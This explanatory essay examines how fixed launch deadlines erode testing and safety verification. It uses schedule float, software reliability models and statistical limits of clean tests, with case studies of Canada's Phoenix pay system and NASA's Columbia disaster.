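# Schedule Pressure and Verification in the Oversight of Fixed-Deadline Deployments

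## Fixed deadlines and the bodies that check the work

Suppose a government department must start paying its 40,000 staff through a new payroll system on 1 April. The minister announced the date a year ago, and the contract for the old system ends on 31 March. The plan was for the builders to finish on 31 December, leaving thirteen weeks for testing, but they finish eight weeks late. By 20 March the testers have run about a third of their tests, several of which failed, and nobody can say whether part-time staff will get the right pay. The department can launch anyway, or break the minister's promise and find another way to pay its staff in April.

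A fixed-deadline deployment puts a system into use on a date that its builders cannot move without political, legal, contractual or reputational consequences. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a study of deadlines in American government by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, similarly defines a deadline as a target time plus a penalty for whoever misses it. It describes some deadlines as nominal and others as carrying a penalty large enough to outweigh everything else, including a reputation for safety. How much pressure a deadline puts on a project therefore depends on who bears the penalty for missing it, and that depends a good deal on where the date came from.

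### Where the date comes from

Many deadlines start as political promises. A minister who breaks such a promise will be embarrassed and may lose votes, and officials' careers may suffer too. Nobody can predict how serious these consequences will be. Because the minister can move the date with a single statement, the deadline looks more flexible than it often feels to the people working on the project.

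A date in a statute is harder to change, because only the legislature can do so unless the act gives a minister the power. An organisation that misses the date has broken the law even if the act names no punishment, and its opponents may take it to court. The delay can also harm the public, for example by leaving claimants with no benefit if the old one lapses by law on the day its replacement should begin.

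Under the Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 13 (Implementation Plan and Testing)*, a set of standard terms for British public buyers, the plan divides the work into milestones, each with a date. The buyer pays for a milestone only after issuing a "satisfaction certificate", which confirms that the work has met the agreed test criteria. The supplier must warn the buyer within two working days of learning that a delay is likely, and moving a milestone requires a formal variation of the contract. If the plan includes delay payments, the supplier also owes a sum for each day after the milestone date, up to a limit. For example, if the charge is £20,000 a day with a limit of 60 days, a supplier that is 30 days late owes £600,000. At 60 days it owes £1.2 million and the daily charge stops, but the buyer may then pursue other financial remedies, which the terms otherwise mostly rule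 out.

American federal buyers use a similar device called liquidated damages, a sum the contractor owes for lateness, which the parties fix in advance. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.501 Policy* allows it only where the government can reasonably expect lateness to cause damage and the amount of damage would be hard to estimate accurately or prove. The rate must be a reasonable forecast of the harm and may not be used to punish the contractor.

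In both systems, the charge applies only to lateness. A supplier that hands over a poorly tested system on time avoids the charge, though it remains responsible for making the system work. The satisfaction certificate is supposed to prevent this, since a supplier without acceptable test results gets neither the certificate nor the milestone payment. But the British terms also let the buyer issue a certificate on condition that the supplier repairs the remaining faults later, and a buyer has a reason to do so when its minister has promised the system for 1 April.

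Finally, a company can set a deadline by announcing a date. If it misses the date, it loses sales and credibility, but it can postpone without anyone else's permission. An externally committed release date, which an AI developer promises to customers, investors, partners or a government, is a deadline of this kind.

Several of these sources can apply at once. The payroll project has a political promise, a supplier's milestone and an expiring contract, all tied to the same week. The supplier might be willing to pay £20,000 a day for another month of work, but the minister might still refuse to wait.

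### Why the checking comes last

Verification, which includes safety evaluation, means gathering evidence by test, inspection or review that a system meets its requirements. Some of this can happen early, such as reviewing a design in the second month or inspecting a part before it is fitted. But testing a complete payroll run, for example, requires a complete payroll system. Faults in how the parts work together, or in how the system handles a full month's data, tend to stay hidden until then.

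Contracts reinforce this order. Under the Government Commercial Agency's terms, the supplier may not submit work for testing until the buyer has certified everything it depends on. The UK Government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025), which accompanies a template for public service contracts, has the supplier produce a general test strategy within 20 days of signature, a detailed plan for each test at least 20 days before that test, and the scripts and data at least 10 days before it. This is sensible, because it's hard to write a test script for a screen that nobody has designed, but it means that much of the detailed test preparation happens when the project may already be late.

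The testing window runs from when a checker receives a system fit to test until the launch decision. In the payroll case, the plan allowed thirteen weeks, but only five remained when the builders finished.

Project planners track spare time under the name of float, or slack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines total float in GAO's *Best Practice 7* as the time an activity can slip before it delays the project's estimated finish. As a sum:

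total float = latest acceptable finish − earliest possible finish

If the payroll tests need ten weeks, the plan, which allowed thirteen, had three weeks of float. The builders then ran eight weeks late, so the float became 3 − 8 = −5 weeks. GAO's *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float* explains that negative float is time a project must recover to meet a fixed date. It also distinguishes total float from free float, which is the time an activity can slip without delaying the next one. The payroll builders had three weeks of total float but no free float, because any delay in their work pushed back the start of testing.

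The activities in a chain share its float (spare time in the schedule), and any of them can use it. Because building comes before testing, the builders can use it first. GAO's *Float Management* states that once the critical path (the chain of dependent tasks that determines the finish date) has no float left, each further day of delay pushes the finish date back a day. If the finish date is fixed, that time has to come out of the remaining work, most of which is testing.

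### Deadlines on builders and deadlines on checkers

The payroll deadline applies to the builders. The testers never agreed to a five-week limit, which resulted from someone else's delay. Other deadlines apply directly to the body that checks the work. Carpenter and colleagues recount that in 1988 Congress gave the US Environmental Protection Agency ten years to re-register 700 pesticide substances, and drug regulators commonly have a set number of months to review each application.

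When a regulator's review period starts with the application, an applicant who files late gets a later answer, and the regulator keeps its full review time. The deadline instead puts pressure on how much information the regulator collects and how long it deliberates within that time. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see a missed deadline, and that a cut in funding may follow quickly. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear, if it appears at all. An agency weighing the risk of a missed deadline against that of a poor decision therefore has a reason to decide on time.

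A review deadline matters only if it is shorter than the time the checker would have taken anyway. Carpenter and colleagues compare it to a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes grading a term paper. A professor who was spending 15 minutes is unaffected, but one who was spending an hour will have to leave something out.

A project can face both kinds of deadline at once, with a launch date for the builder and a review period for the regulator. Distinguishing them is useful because earlier delivery would solve the payroll testers' problem but would not help a regulator whose review period is too short for the question.

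### Who checks, and what each may do

A national audit office examines how government spends public money and reports to the legislature. The preface to GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) lists helping Congress oversee the federal government among the office's duties, and the guide gives auditors a standard for judging whether a project's timetable is credible. Audit offices rarely stop a launch themselves. They publish reports, make recommendations, and rely on legislators to ask difficult questions. For example, the Auditor General of Canada's *Procuring Complex Information Technology Solutions* (2021) cites the auditors' 2018 recommendation that the government require independent reviews of the key decisions on whether to proceed with each government-wide IT project.

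Safety regulators can refuse permission for work to continue. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does this through hold points, which are stages that work may not pass until a named checker has agreed. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), describes two ways to set one. "Primary powers" come from the conditions of the operator's site licence, and an operator that defies them commits an offence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. "Derived powers" come from the operator's own procedures, in which it agrees to wait for ONR at certain stages. Derived powers have no statutory basis, but ONR uses them because they are more flexible, and it can consider turning to the primary powers if the operator ignores them. ONR may also modify, revise or withdraw a consent after giving it, under the conditions in its *Licence condition handbook*.

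ONR may also set hold points on construction and early commissioning, even though these stages may carry no immediate nuclear hazard, so that an operator doesn't rule out safer options by building before anyone has assessed them.

A regulator needs time to make proper use of its power to refuse. ONR typically advises operators to allow three months for a permission, and asks them to plan their submissions so that its review stays off the critical path as far as possible. When a programme is short of time, inspectors may read a mature draft early, but to protect their independence they give no formal feedback until they receive the final version. An operator that submits its safety case a fortnight before an announced start date puts ONR in roughly the same position as the payroll testers, with the important difference that ONR can let the date pass.

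Inspectors examine a site, a factory or a product and record what they find, but they may not have the power to make regulatory decisions alone. For ONR's formal permissions, the lead inspector is responsible for getting the document right, a second inspector checks it independently, and someone with delegated authority issues it. All of this work uses inspection capacity, which is the number of checks of a given depth that a body can complete in a given time.

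Independent testers have an advisory role. The fullest form of their work is independent verification and validation, which means testing and review by a body that does not answer to the project's managers. Ordinary contract testing is less independent. The UK Government guidance expects the supplier to run most tests itself, while the buyer has the right to watch and audit. Under the Government Commercial Agency terms, the buyer's test witnesses may read the documents, log faults, demand to see a repair working and write their own report, but they may not help run any test. The buyer then decides what to do. External evaluators, which test AI models, also belong in this group when they can only advise.

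Internal reviewers, such as a quality department or a company safety committee, answer to the organisation. They often know the system best and see it earliest; ONR expects a safety case to clear the operator's final internal committee before it reaches the regulator. Some can block a launch under their organisation's own rules. But the executives who promised the date may also control the reviewers' budgets and promotions.

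### Launch decisions and waivers

All this evidence informs the go/no-go decision, the formal decision on whether to launch. The organisation that owns the system usually makes it, using information from the checkers. British government contracts can include the decision as an "Authority to Proceed" milestone, which moves a service from construction into live operation. UK Government guidance tells buyers to give authority to proceed and never to "accept" a service, so that the supplier keeps the risk of having failed to meet the specification. It also warns that buyers who want the right to stop at no cost after a successful pilot need to amend the standard contract.

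Work cannot continue past a hold point until the checker agrees, so it stays stopped if the checker has doubts or the check is delayed. When a go/no-go meeting takes place two weeks before a public deadline, however, participants may need a strong reason to stop, and half-finished tests may not be enough.

An organisation can also launch with a requirement unmet if somebody grants a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed anyway. Under NASA's software rules, a deviation releases a project from a requirement before the agency has placed that requirement under formal change control, and a waiver releases it afterwards. Both must be documented, so a waiver leaves a record, while a quietly skipped test might not.

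Under NASA's *NPR 8715.3E*, whoever is responsible for overseeing a requirement has the power to grant relief from it. For mission assurance rules, that person is the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance, who delegates most of this authority to safety officials within individual programmes but keeps some of it, including the authority to grant relief from the rules on orbital debris.

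## How a late build uses up the time for testing

The payroll project planned thirteen weeks of testing and got five. A short formula gives the loss for any project whose end date can't move. Call the total time T, the planned build time B, and the build overrun s, as a share of the planned build. The build then takes (1 + s)B, and the testers get whatever remains:

testing time left = T − (1 + s)B

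A 12-month project might plan 8 months for building and 4 for testing. If building runs 25% over, it takes 10 months and leaves 2 for testing, half the planned time. If T is the total time, B is the planned building time and s is the overrun as a fraction of B, the share of testing time lost is sB/(T − B). This is 2s here because the plan gave building twice as long as testing. An overrun of 50% would therefore leave no time for testing. If the plan were 10 months for building and 2 for testing, an overrun of only 20% would do the same.

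*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, cites an estimate that 60–80% of software projects run late. It also found that time pressure shows up most often in testing and quality assurance, because that work comes last.

The formula slightly underrates teams that test parts of the system as they finish them, since they have done some of their testing before the build ends. It also wrongly treats every month of testing as equally valuable.

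### How many defects a shorter test leaves

Testers usually find many defects in the first weeks and fewer as time goes on. The Goel–Okumoto model describes this pattern with a curve:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the number of defects the testers can expect to have found by time t, a is the number they would find if they tested forever, and b is the rate at which they find any given defect. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) derives the curve from the equation dm/dt = b(a − m), which means that the testers find defects at a rate proportional to the number still hidden.

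Suppose the software contains 200 defects and b is 0.5 a month. The testers then find about 39% of the remaining defects each month (figures rounded):

| Month of testing | Defects found that month | Defects still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 121 |
| 2 | 48 | 74 |
| 3 | 29 | 45 |
| 4 | 18 | 27 |

Four months of testing leave about 27 defects and two months leave about 74, so halving the time multiplies the remaining defects by 2.7. If users exercise the system the way the testers did, they will run into about 29 defects in the first month after the shorter test and about 11 after the longer one.

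These numbers depend on strong assumptions. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists a constant detection rate for each fault and instant, perfect repairs. Real repairs take time, and programmers rushing to meet a launch date may well introduce new faults while fixing old ones.

Faults also differ in how easy they are to find. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The chance of failure on a given input fell from 0.98 to 0.11, then to 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.0008. If every bug had been equally easy to trigger, these drops would have been about the same size, but a couple of bugs caused nearly all the failures. A team that estimates b from the busy first weeks of testing will therefore tend to overestimate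 how quickly it can find the remaining faults.

Testing may also find defects slowly at first. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes an alternative model by Ohba, who argued that faults depend on one another and observed an S-shaped curve. Early testing then finds fewer defects, and later testing finds more. If we set the rate in Ohba's formula so that four months of testing again leave 27 of the 200 defects, two months leave about 95 instead of 74. A late build would then leave more defects in the system than the simpler model predicts.

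Finally, the amount of testing done in a month can vary widely. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, therefore replace calendar time with testing effort, such as computer hours or staff time. They use data from two real projects with testing periods of similar length. One team removed 328 faults from a large database application in 19 weeks, and much longer testing later raised the total to 358, so about 8% had remained. On a military command system, nine programmers removed 136 faults in 21 weeks, but the total eventually reached 188, so about 28% had remained. A project can partly make up for a lost month by adding testers or better tools, but only if they are ready when the build arrives.

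### When it pays to stop testing

No project can test until it has found every defect, so someone has to decide when to stop. Huang and Lyu credit Okumoto and Goel with the first analysis of this decision in terms of costs and benefits. Their rule, which Awasthi and Chaudhary restate, uses three costs:

- c1 is the cost of fixing a defect during testing.
- c2 is the cost of fixing a defect once the system is in use. Huang and Lyu, citing earlier work by Boehm, put it at roughly ten times c1.
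- c3 is the cost of testing for one unit of time, here a month.

The best testing time is then:

T* = (1/b) ln[(c2 − c1)ab/c3]

After T months, the testers find defects at a rate of abe^(−bT) a month, and each one they find saves c2 − c1. They should keep testing until the monthly saving falls to the monthly cost of testing. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the rule.

In the example, let c2 − c1 be £10,000 and c3 be £100,000. At the start of testing, the testers find 100 defects a month, which saves £1 million a month at a cost of £100,000. The rate falls to 10 a month after (1/0.5) × ln 10, or about 4.6 months, when the saving equals the cost. The original plan of 4 months was therefore close to the best choice.

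Launching after 4.6 months costs about £661,000 in testing and later repairs, excluding the basic cost of fixing 200 defects, which every option includes. Launching after 4 months costs only slightly more, at £671,000, but launching after 2 months costs £936,000.

Now suppose the build runs late, leaving only two months for testing before the fixed date. The optimum is still 4.6 months because the software hasn't changed, but the project can't reach it. Since every extra month up to 4.6 reduces the total cost, the cheapest remaining choice is to test until the last day and launch with 74 defects. The fixed date then costs the project about £275,000.

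If the project can pay to move the date, we can use the same arithmetic to decide when it should. With a one-off penalty, delay is worthwhile if the penalty is below £275,000. If the penalty grows over time, the project should compare each month's penalty with the net saving from another month of testing. At the end of month two, further testing saves money at a rate of about £368,000 a month and costs £100,000 a month, so the project should launch on time if delay costs more than £268,000 a month. The supplier in the earlier contract example owed £20,000 a day, or about £600,000 a month, so on these figures it should never ask for more time to test.

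Awasthi and Chaudhary note that the cost of delay can go into c3, and that if c3 is high enough the best amount of testing is none. In this example that happens once c3 reaches £1 million a month. We think this is a reason to count the cost of defects carefully too. As they define it, c2 covers only the cost of fixing a defect, and not the rent that an unpaid employee can't pay. If the true difference between c2 and c1 is £100,000 per defect, the best testing time rises from 4.6 months to 9.2. The person who decides on the launch may also not bear these costs. A supplier feels the delay charge immediately, while most of the harm from a wrong payslip falls on the employees.

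### What a clean test can prove

The length of a test matters even if the software passed. A short test with no failures is weak evidence that the software is reliable, and it is easy to estimate how weak.

If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% level, the largest plausible p is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n when n is large. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations, and apply it to series of more than 30 patients.

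Suppose the payroll testers can check 300 randomly chosen payslips a month. If they find no errors in four months, their 1,200 clean results give an upper bound of 0.25% on the error rate. Among 40,000 staff, that still allows for up to 100 wrong payslips a month. After only two months with no errors, the bound is twice as high, at 0.5% or 200 wrong payslips a month, even if the software is just as good.

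One failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that needed 300 clean trials now needs about 475 to support the same claim. If the programmers repair the fault, the testers have a new version of the software and, strictly speaking, should start counting again. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise found that each additional failure requires significantly more testing. If tests go badly on a late project, there is no time for the extra trials.

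The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Often they aren't, because some kinds of input cause failures in clusters. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao use a model with one extra number, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If the trials are independent, software that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. If 90% of failures lead straight to another one, that chance rises to 73%. At 100%, it is 99%, and running more trials after the first doesn't change it. In the payroll case, testers who spend two months checking pay for full-time staff may learn nothing about a fault that affects only part-time staff.

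Salako and Zhao handle such doubts with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor first states only the beliefs that the earlier evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the software fails less than once in a thousand uses. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend this approach to find the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. These methods can't replace missing tests, but they show how much of a claim rests on the tests and how much on design reviews and other earlier work.

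For the most dangerous systems, even the full testing window would be far too short. Butler and Finelli consider software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy running, the expected wait for a single failure is over 1.1 million years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. They show that models like Goel–Okumoto, which predict how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs, can't make up for the lack of testing time. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". So a shorter test matters most for the many ordinary systems, such as payrolls, where a few more months of testing could show whether the system is reliable enough.

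### How pressure creates more work

So far we have assumed that the number of defects doesn't depend on how late the build is. In practice, builders who are behind schedule try to catch up, which may create more defects.

System dynamics simulates quantities that build up over time and affect one another. In a project model, one of these is work that looks finished but contains undiscovered errors. When somebody finds an error, the task goes back on the list, a cycle researchers call the rework loop. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and gets 20% of them wrong, including the ones it redoes. It will have to do 100 + 20 + 4 + ..., or 125 tasks in total. If the team rushes and gets 30% wrong, the total rises to about 143, and it would have to work 14% faster to finish at the same time.

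Abdel-Hamid developed a well-known model of how schedule pressure affects software development, which he and Madnick described in several articles. According to Kuutila and colleagues, he based it on interviews and asked software managers to review it. In the model, schedule pressure increases the error rate and wastes effort but does not make development faster. In a later model by Rahmandad and Weiss, also based on interviews, developers work harder under pressure but begin to skip code reviews, tests of individual parts and documentation.

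Skipping reviews is especially harmful in a project with a fixed date. A review can catch an error in the week someone makes it, while there is still time to fix it. Without the review, the error stays hidden until the testers get the whole system, and fixing it takes time from a testing window that is already short. This puts the project further behind, which adds to the pressure. Kuutila and colleagues cite a survey of 226 people in which 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to software reviews.

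If rushing increases the number of defects in the earlier example from 200 to 250, 92 defects remain after two months of testing instead of 74. In that case, the late build both adds defects and reduces the time available to find them.

We should not rely too heavily on these models, because the modelers chose how to link pressure to errors. Most of the models Kuutila and colleagues reviewed assume that a compressed schedule increases total effort, but a few assume the opposite. An early study of 47 real projects found that effort could rise or fall.

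### What studies of time pressure found

Experiments offer more direct evidence. In one by Mäntylä and Itkonen, testers under time pressure found fewer defects in total than testers with more time, but more per hour. Mäntylä and Itkonen calculated that several testers working separately under pressure could find 71% more defects for the same total effort, though someone would then have to sort out the duplicates. This is encouraging for a late project with plenty of testers, but not for one with the same few testers and half the time.

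Other experiments gave different results. In one by Mäntylä and colleagues, participants reviewed requirements and wrote test cases more efficiently under time pressure. They found somewhat fewer defects in the requirements, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and their test cases were about as good. Topi and colleagues asked people to write database queries. Those under time pressure wrote fewer correct queries and didn't work any faster. Topi and colleagues suggest that the participants had no good way to speed up this kind of task.

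Studies of companies are also mixed. Cataldo studied distributed software projects and measured time pressure by how many tasks people were doing at once. Going from the lowest level of time pressure to the highest increased the expected number of defects by 47%. But Hale and colleagues compared projects with expedited and normal schedules at another company and did not find significantly more defects in the expedited ones.

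Moderate pressure may even help. Maruping and colleagues surveyed software teams and found an inverted U, in which some pressure improved how teams worked but too much made it worse. This harm disappeared where managers were good at pacing and coordinating the work. Nan and Harter found a similar curve for budget pressure in 66 projects, where time and effort first fell and then rose as pressure increased.

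In Kuutila and colleagues' count of quantitative results, seven papers found that time pressure improved efficiency, two found that it improved efficiency up to a point and then reduced it, and two found that it made efficiency worse. Nine papers found that quality declined under time pressure, and three found that it improved. Of those three, two had results that were almost certainly noise, and the third reported only a simple correlation. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that small to medium pressure improves efficiency, and that pressure reduces quality, probably because people spend less time on the work.

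It's unclear how far this applies to a launch that politicians have promised. Many of the experiments gave students short tasks and never made them deal with the consequences of their mistakes. Kuutila and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the experiments had better results than the simulations, since people gain speed immediately but their errors cause problems later. A team that is a week behind probably resembles those in the experiments, but one that has lost half of its testing time and can't move the date seems closer to the harmful end of the curve.

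### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes the Canadian government's effort, begun in 2009, to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, was also moving the pay staff of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The government expected the two changes to save about $70 million a year, starting in 2016–17.

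The trouble began in 2012, when IBM, the contractor, said that the software would cost $274 million. The Treasury Board, which controls government spending, had approved $155 million in 2009. The three executives responsible for Phoenix worked with IBM to cut the project until it fitted the budget, and the department did not consider asking for more money. The executives removed some functions, decided not to test others, and assigned fewer people to the work. They also reduced the planned gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two.

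The Phoenix executives removed or deferred more than 100 important functions. For example, Phoenix could not process requests for retroactive pay, which an employee receives after filling in for a superior. It also could not automatically calculate certain pay increases for people in such temporary roles. The executives planned to add the missing functions only after all 101 departments and agencies had moved to the new system. They did not check whether the expected savings still made sense without those functions.

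The department had listed the 984 functions pay advisers would need from the start. The auditors examined 111 of these and found that 30 were missing when Phoenix went live. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and the department never retested those functions. So about 46 of the 111 functions, roughly two in five, were either missing or had failed their only test.

Nobody tested Phoenix as a whole system before the launch, and the department did not finish the final tests by pay advisers. It had planned a pilot to try the software in a real setting with one department while the old system continued to pay people. The executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, and because they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. Those defects were also what made the pilot necessary. The department did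 not assess what it would lose by going without the pilot.

The pay centre wasn't ready either. The department expected each of its 460 advisers to handle 200 employees' files, or 92,000 in total. By July 2015 it knew they could manage only about 150 each, or 69,000. It still planned to send them another 92,000 files and assumed that Phoenix would more than double their productivity.

The executives knew about much of this before the launch. They had a summary of test results that listed major unresolved defects. They knew that some tests had failed or were incomplete, and that the department did not expect to address serious security risks until December 2016. In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies reported significant concerns, including about the incomplete and unsuccessful testing. On 11 February the consulting firm Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or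 on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay needs, and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider these recommendations before the launch. A week after Gartner's warning, they told the department's most senior official that everything was ready.

In late January the department told senior officials from across the government that it lacked the funds and the pay advisers to keep the old system going. A delay would also mean asking the Treasury Board for more money, and the next chance to launch might be a long time away.

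Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. The auditors later calculated that 30% of employees had errors in their pay of 6 April, two weeks before the second wave. With the original seven-month gap, the department would have had time to respond to such errors before moving everyone else. A year later, the share of employees with pay errors had risen to 51%. By June 2017, employees were waiting for the government to deal with more than 494,500 pay requests, and overpayments and underpayments totalled more than $520 million.

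Poor testing was only part of the cause. Requests were already piling up before Phoenix, because many experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi and their replacements were still learning the job. The budget also led to the first cuts, before the schedule became so tight. But in the Auditor General of Canada's view, the weaknesses the department already knew about were serious enough that it should not have launched the system. By the time of the 2018 report, Phoenix had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and was still less efficient than the system it replaced.

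## How launch decisions and safety standards bend to the date

An official who is told only that everything is ready, as the Phoenix executives reported, can approve a launch without knowing what the testers know. If the evidence is still incomplete at the deadline, people can move toward launch in small steps by softening their reports, asking for proof of danger instead of proof of safety, accepting known defects, and sometimes changing the requirement itself.

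### How bad news gets softer on its way up

By 20 March, the testers on the payroll project can't say whether part-time staff will get the right pay. Their manager expects a fix within days, so she reports "some open issues" with part-time pay. The project director tells the department's board that testing is nearly complete, and the minister hears that the system will be ready for 1 April. Each of them could defend their wording, but the minister now believes the system will be ready, which none of the testers would say.

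The chance that a warning is weakened grows with each person it passes through. Suppose it must pass through four people, each with an 80% chance of passing it on at full strength. It then reaches the top intact 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the approaching date lowers each person's chance to 60%, the figure falls to 13%.

Researchers call the reluctance to report bad news about a troubled project the mum effect. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes an experiment that tested an explanation of the effect by varying two factors. One of them was how much harm the project's failure would do if someone kept quiet. The study covered reporting both inside and outside the organisation.

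*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) reports a controlled laboratory experiment on how time urgency and responsibility for the fault affect people's willingness to report bad news. Responsibility affected willingness both directly and indirectly, while urgency affected it only indirectly, through another factor.

Urgency can silence people, but Park and colleagues suggest that managers may hear more bad news if they stress how little time remains to correct defects before delivery. They also found that a client's employees may be more likely to speak up when an outside supplier is at fault, provided the supplier can't hide the problem completely.

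This advice would suit the payroll project in February, when a warning could still lead to a repair. By late March, when a warning may lead only to a broken promise, the same urgency could well push people to stay silent. The fear of damaging a career is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so real employees may be more reluctant to speak up than the participants were.

### Who has to prove what

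A department can require someone to show that a system is safe before it goes live, or it can launch the system unless someone shows that it is unsafe. The two rules will often lead to the same decision when there is plenty of evidence, but they can lead to opposite decisions after a short test.

Suppose the department allows errors in at most 0.25% of payslips, and the new system gets 0.5% wrong, twice the limit. The testers again check 300 random payslips a month and work to the 95% level. This is the chance that the faulty system goes live:

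| Testing time | Payslips checked | If someone must show it is safe | If someone must show it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 150 | 0% | 96% |
| 2 months | 600 | 0% | 82% |
| 4 months | 1,200 | 0.2% | 61% |

Showing that the system is safe takes about 1,200 payslips without an error, so a shorter test cannot show it. Showing that the system is unsafe after two months takes five errors among 600 payslips. Four would not be enough, because a system at the limit would produce four or more by chance about 7% of the time. The faulty system produces only three on average. By shortening the test, a late build therefore makes a launch harder under the strict rule and easier under the lenient one.

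The strict rule can also fail a system that meets the limit. A system that gets only 0.05% of payslips wrong, a fifth of the limit, would still have a 45% chance of failing after four months, because a single error is enough to fail. A manager who complains that the testers want too much may be right.

The chair of a go/no-go meeting in late March can change from one rule to the other without announcing it, just by asking whether anyone can show that the payroll will fail. Probably no one will be able to show this after five weeks of testing.

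### Accepting defects and changing the rule

The payroll team might seek a waiver to launch on 1 April with the part-time fault unrepaired. A carefully drafted waiver would describe the fault, require clerks to check every part-time payslip by hand, and expire at the end of May. But the launch could also go ahead under a carelessly drafted waiver that records only that the department accepts the risk.

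Officials often consider waivers one at a time, so perhaps nobody has approved the total risk. A 0.5% chance of a serious failure from one waiver may sound tolerable, but twenty such waivers carry a combined chance of about 9.5% if the risks are independent.

A safety requirement can begin to look unnecessary after a few successful launches with the same waiver. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, saw this happen with the seals on its rockets. The seals were not designed to erode, but hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, and NASA took the success of those flights as evidence of safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints his explanation that when engineers can't work fast enough to meet strict standards, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time".

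Changing a requirement can be the right decision, because some rules are stricter than safety requires. But a waiver keeps the requirement in force and leaves a record of the exception, whereas removing the requirement leaves no exception to record, because the project complies with every remaining rule.

### Columbia and the space station date

Columbia, another NASA shuttle, broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had hit the shuttle's left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked into the date of 19 February 2004, when another shuttle was due to carry a section called Node 2 to the International Space Station, completing the core of the station's American part.

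In 2001 the station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. That year's replanning produced the date. Managers thought it realistic at the time and assumed they could move it if circumstances changed.

By late summer 2002, NASA needed to launch 10 flights in less than 16 months to meet its date for the Node 2 launch. Managers briefed the head of the agency every month, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the days of margin left before that launch. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

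To recover lost time, the managers reduced some tests and structural inspections, ran more tasks in parallel and planned to use holidays and a third shift. In December 2002 they showed the head of the agency a slide on which they forecast that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004 but kept the target at 19 February.

Several senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure to meet the launch date. Many workers disagreed, and the board found that the weight of evidence supported them. Managers praised people for every extra day they found in the schedule, and nobody wanted to be the one to say, "We can't make that date."

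NASA had tolerated falling foam long before the deadline existed. The original design rules didn't allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, but debris damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem.

Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a block of foam near where the tank attached to the shuttle. Until October 2002, NASA classed every loss it noticed there as an In-Flight Anomaly. That classification worked much like a hold point, because someone had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch.

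NASA could lift this hold without fixing the foam. In 1992, a foam strike caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One office closed its anomaly two days before the next flight by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". Another closed its own by deciding that the loss of foam was not a safety issue. The offices disagreed about whether there was any danger, but both decisions removed an obstacle to the next flight without requiring a fix.

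On 7 October 2002, the shuttle Atlantis lost a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of bipod foam, apparently the debris that hit one of its booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an In-Flight Anomaly. For the first time after a known bipod loss, the programme's control board declined. It instead assigned an "action", asking the tank engineers to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, after the next launch, which was scheduled for 10 November. NASA later moved the deadline until after Columbia's planned return, so two shuttles could fly before the answer was due.

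Assigning an action for the foam loss instead of declaring it an In-Flight Anomaly shifted the burden of proof. An In-Flight Anomaly would have stopped the next launch until someone had dealt with the foam, but an action let launches continue while engineers investigated. At the next flight's readiness review, managers formally accepted an argument that flying with foam losses was safe.

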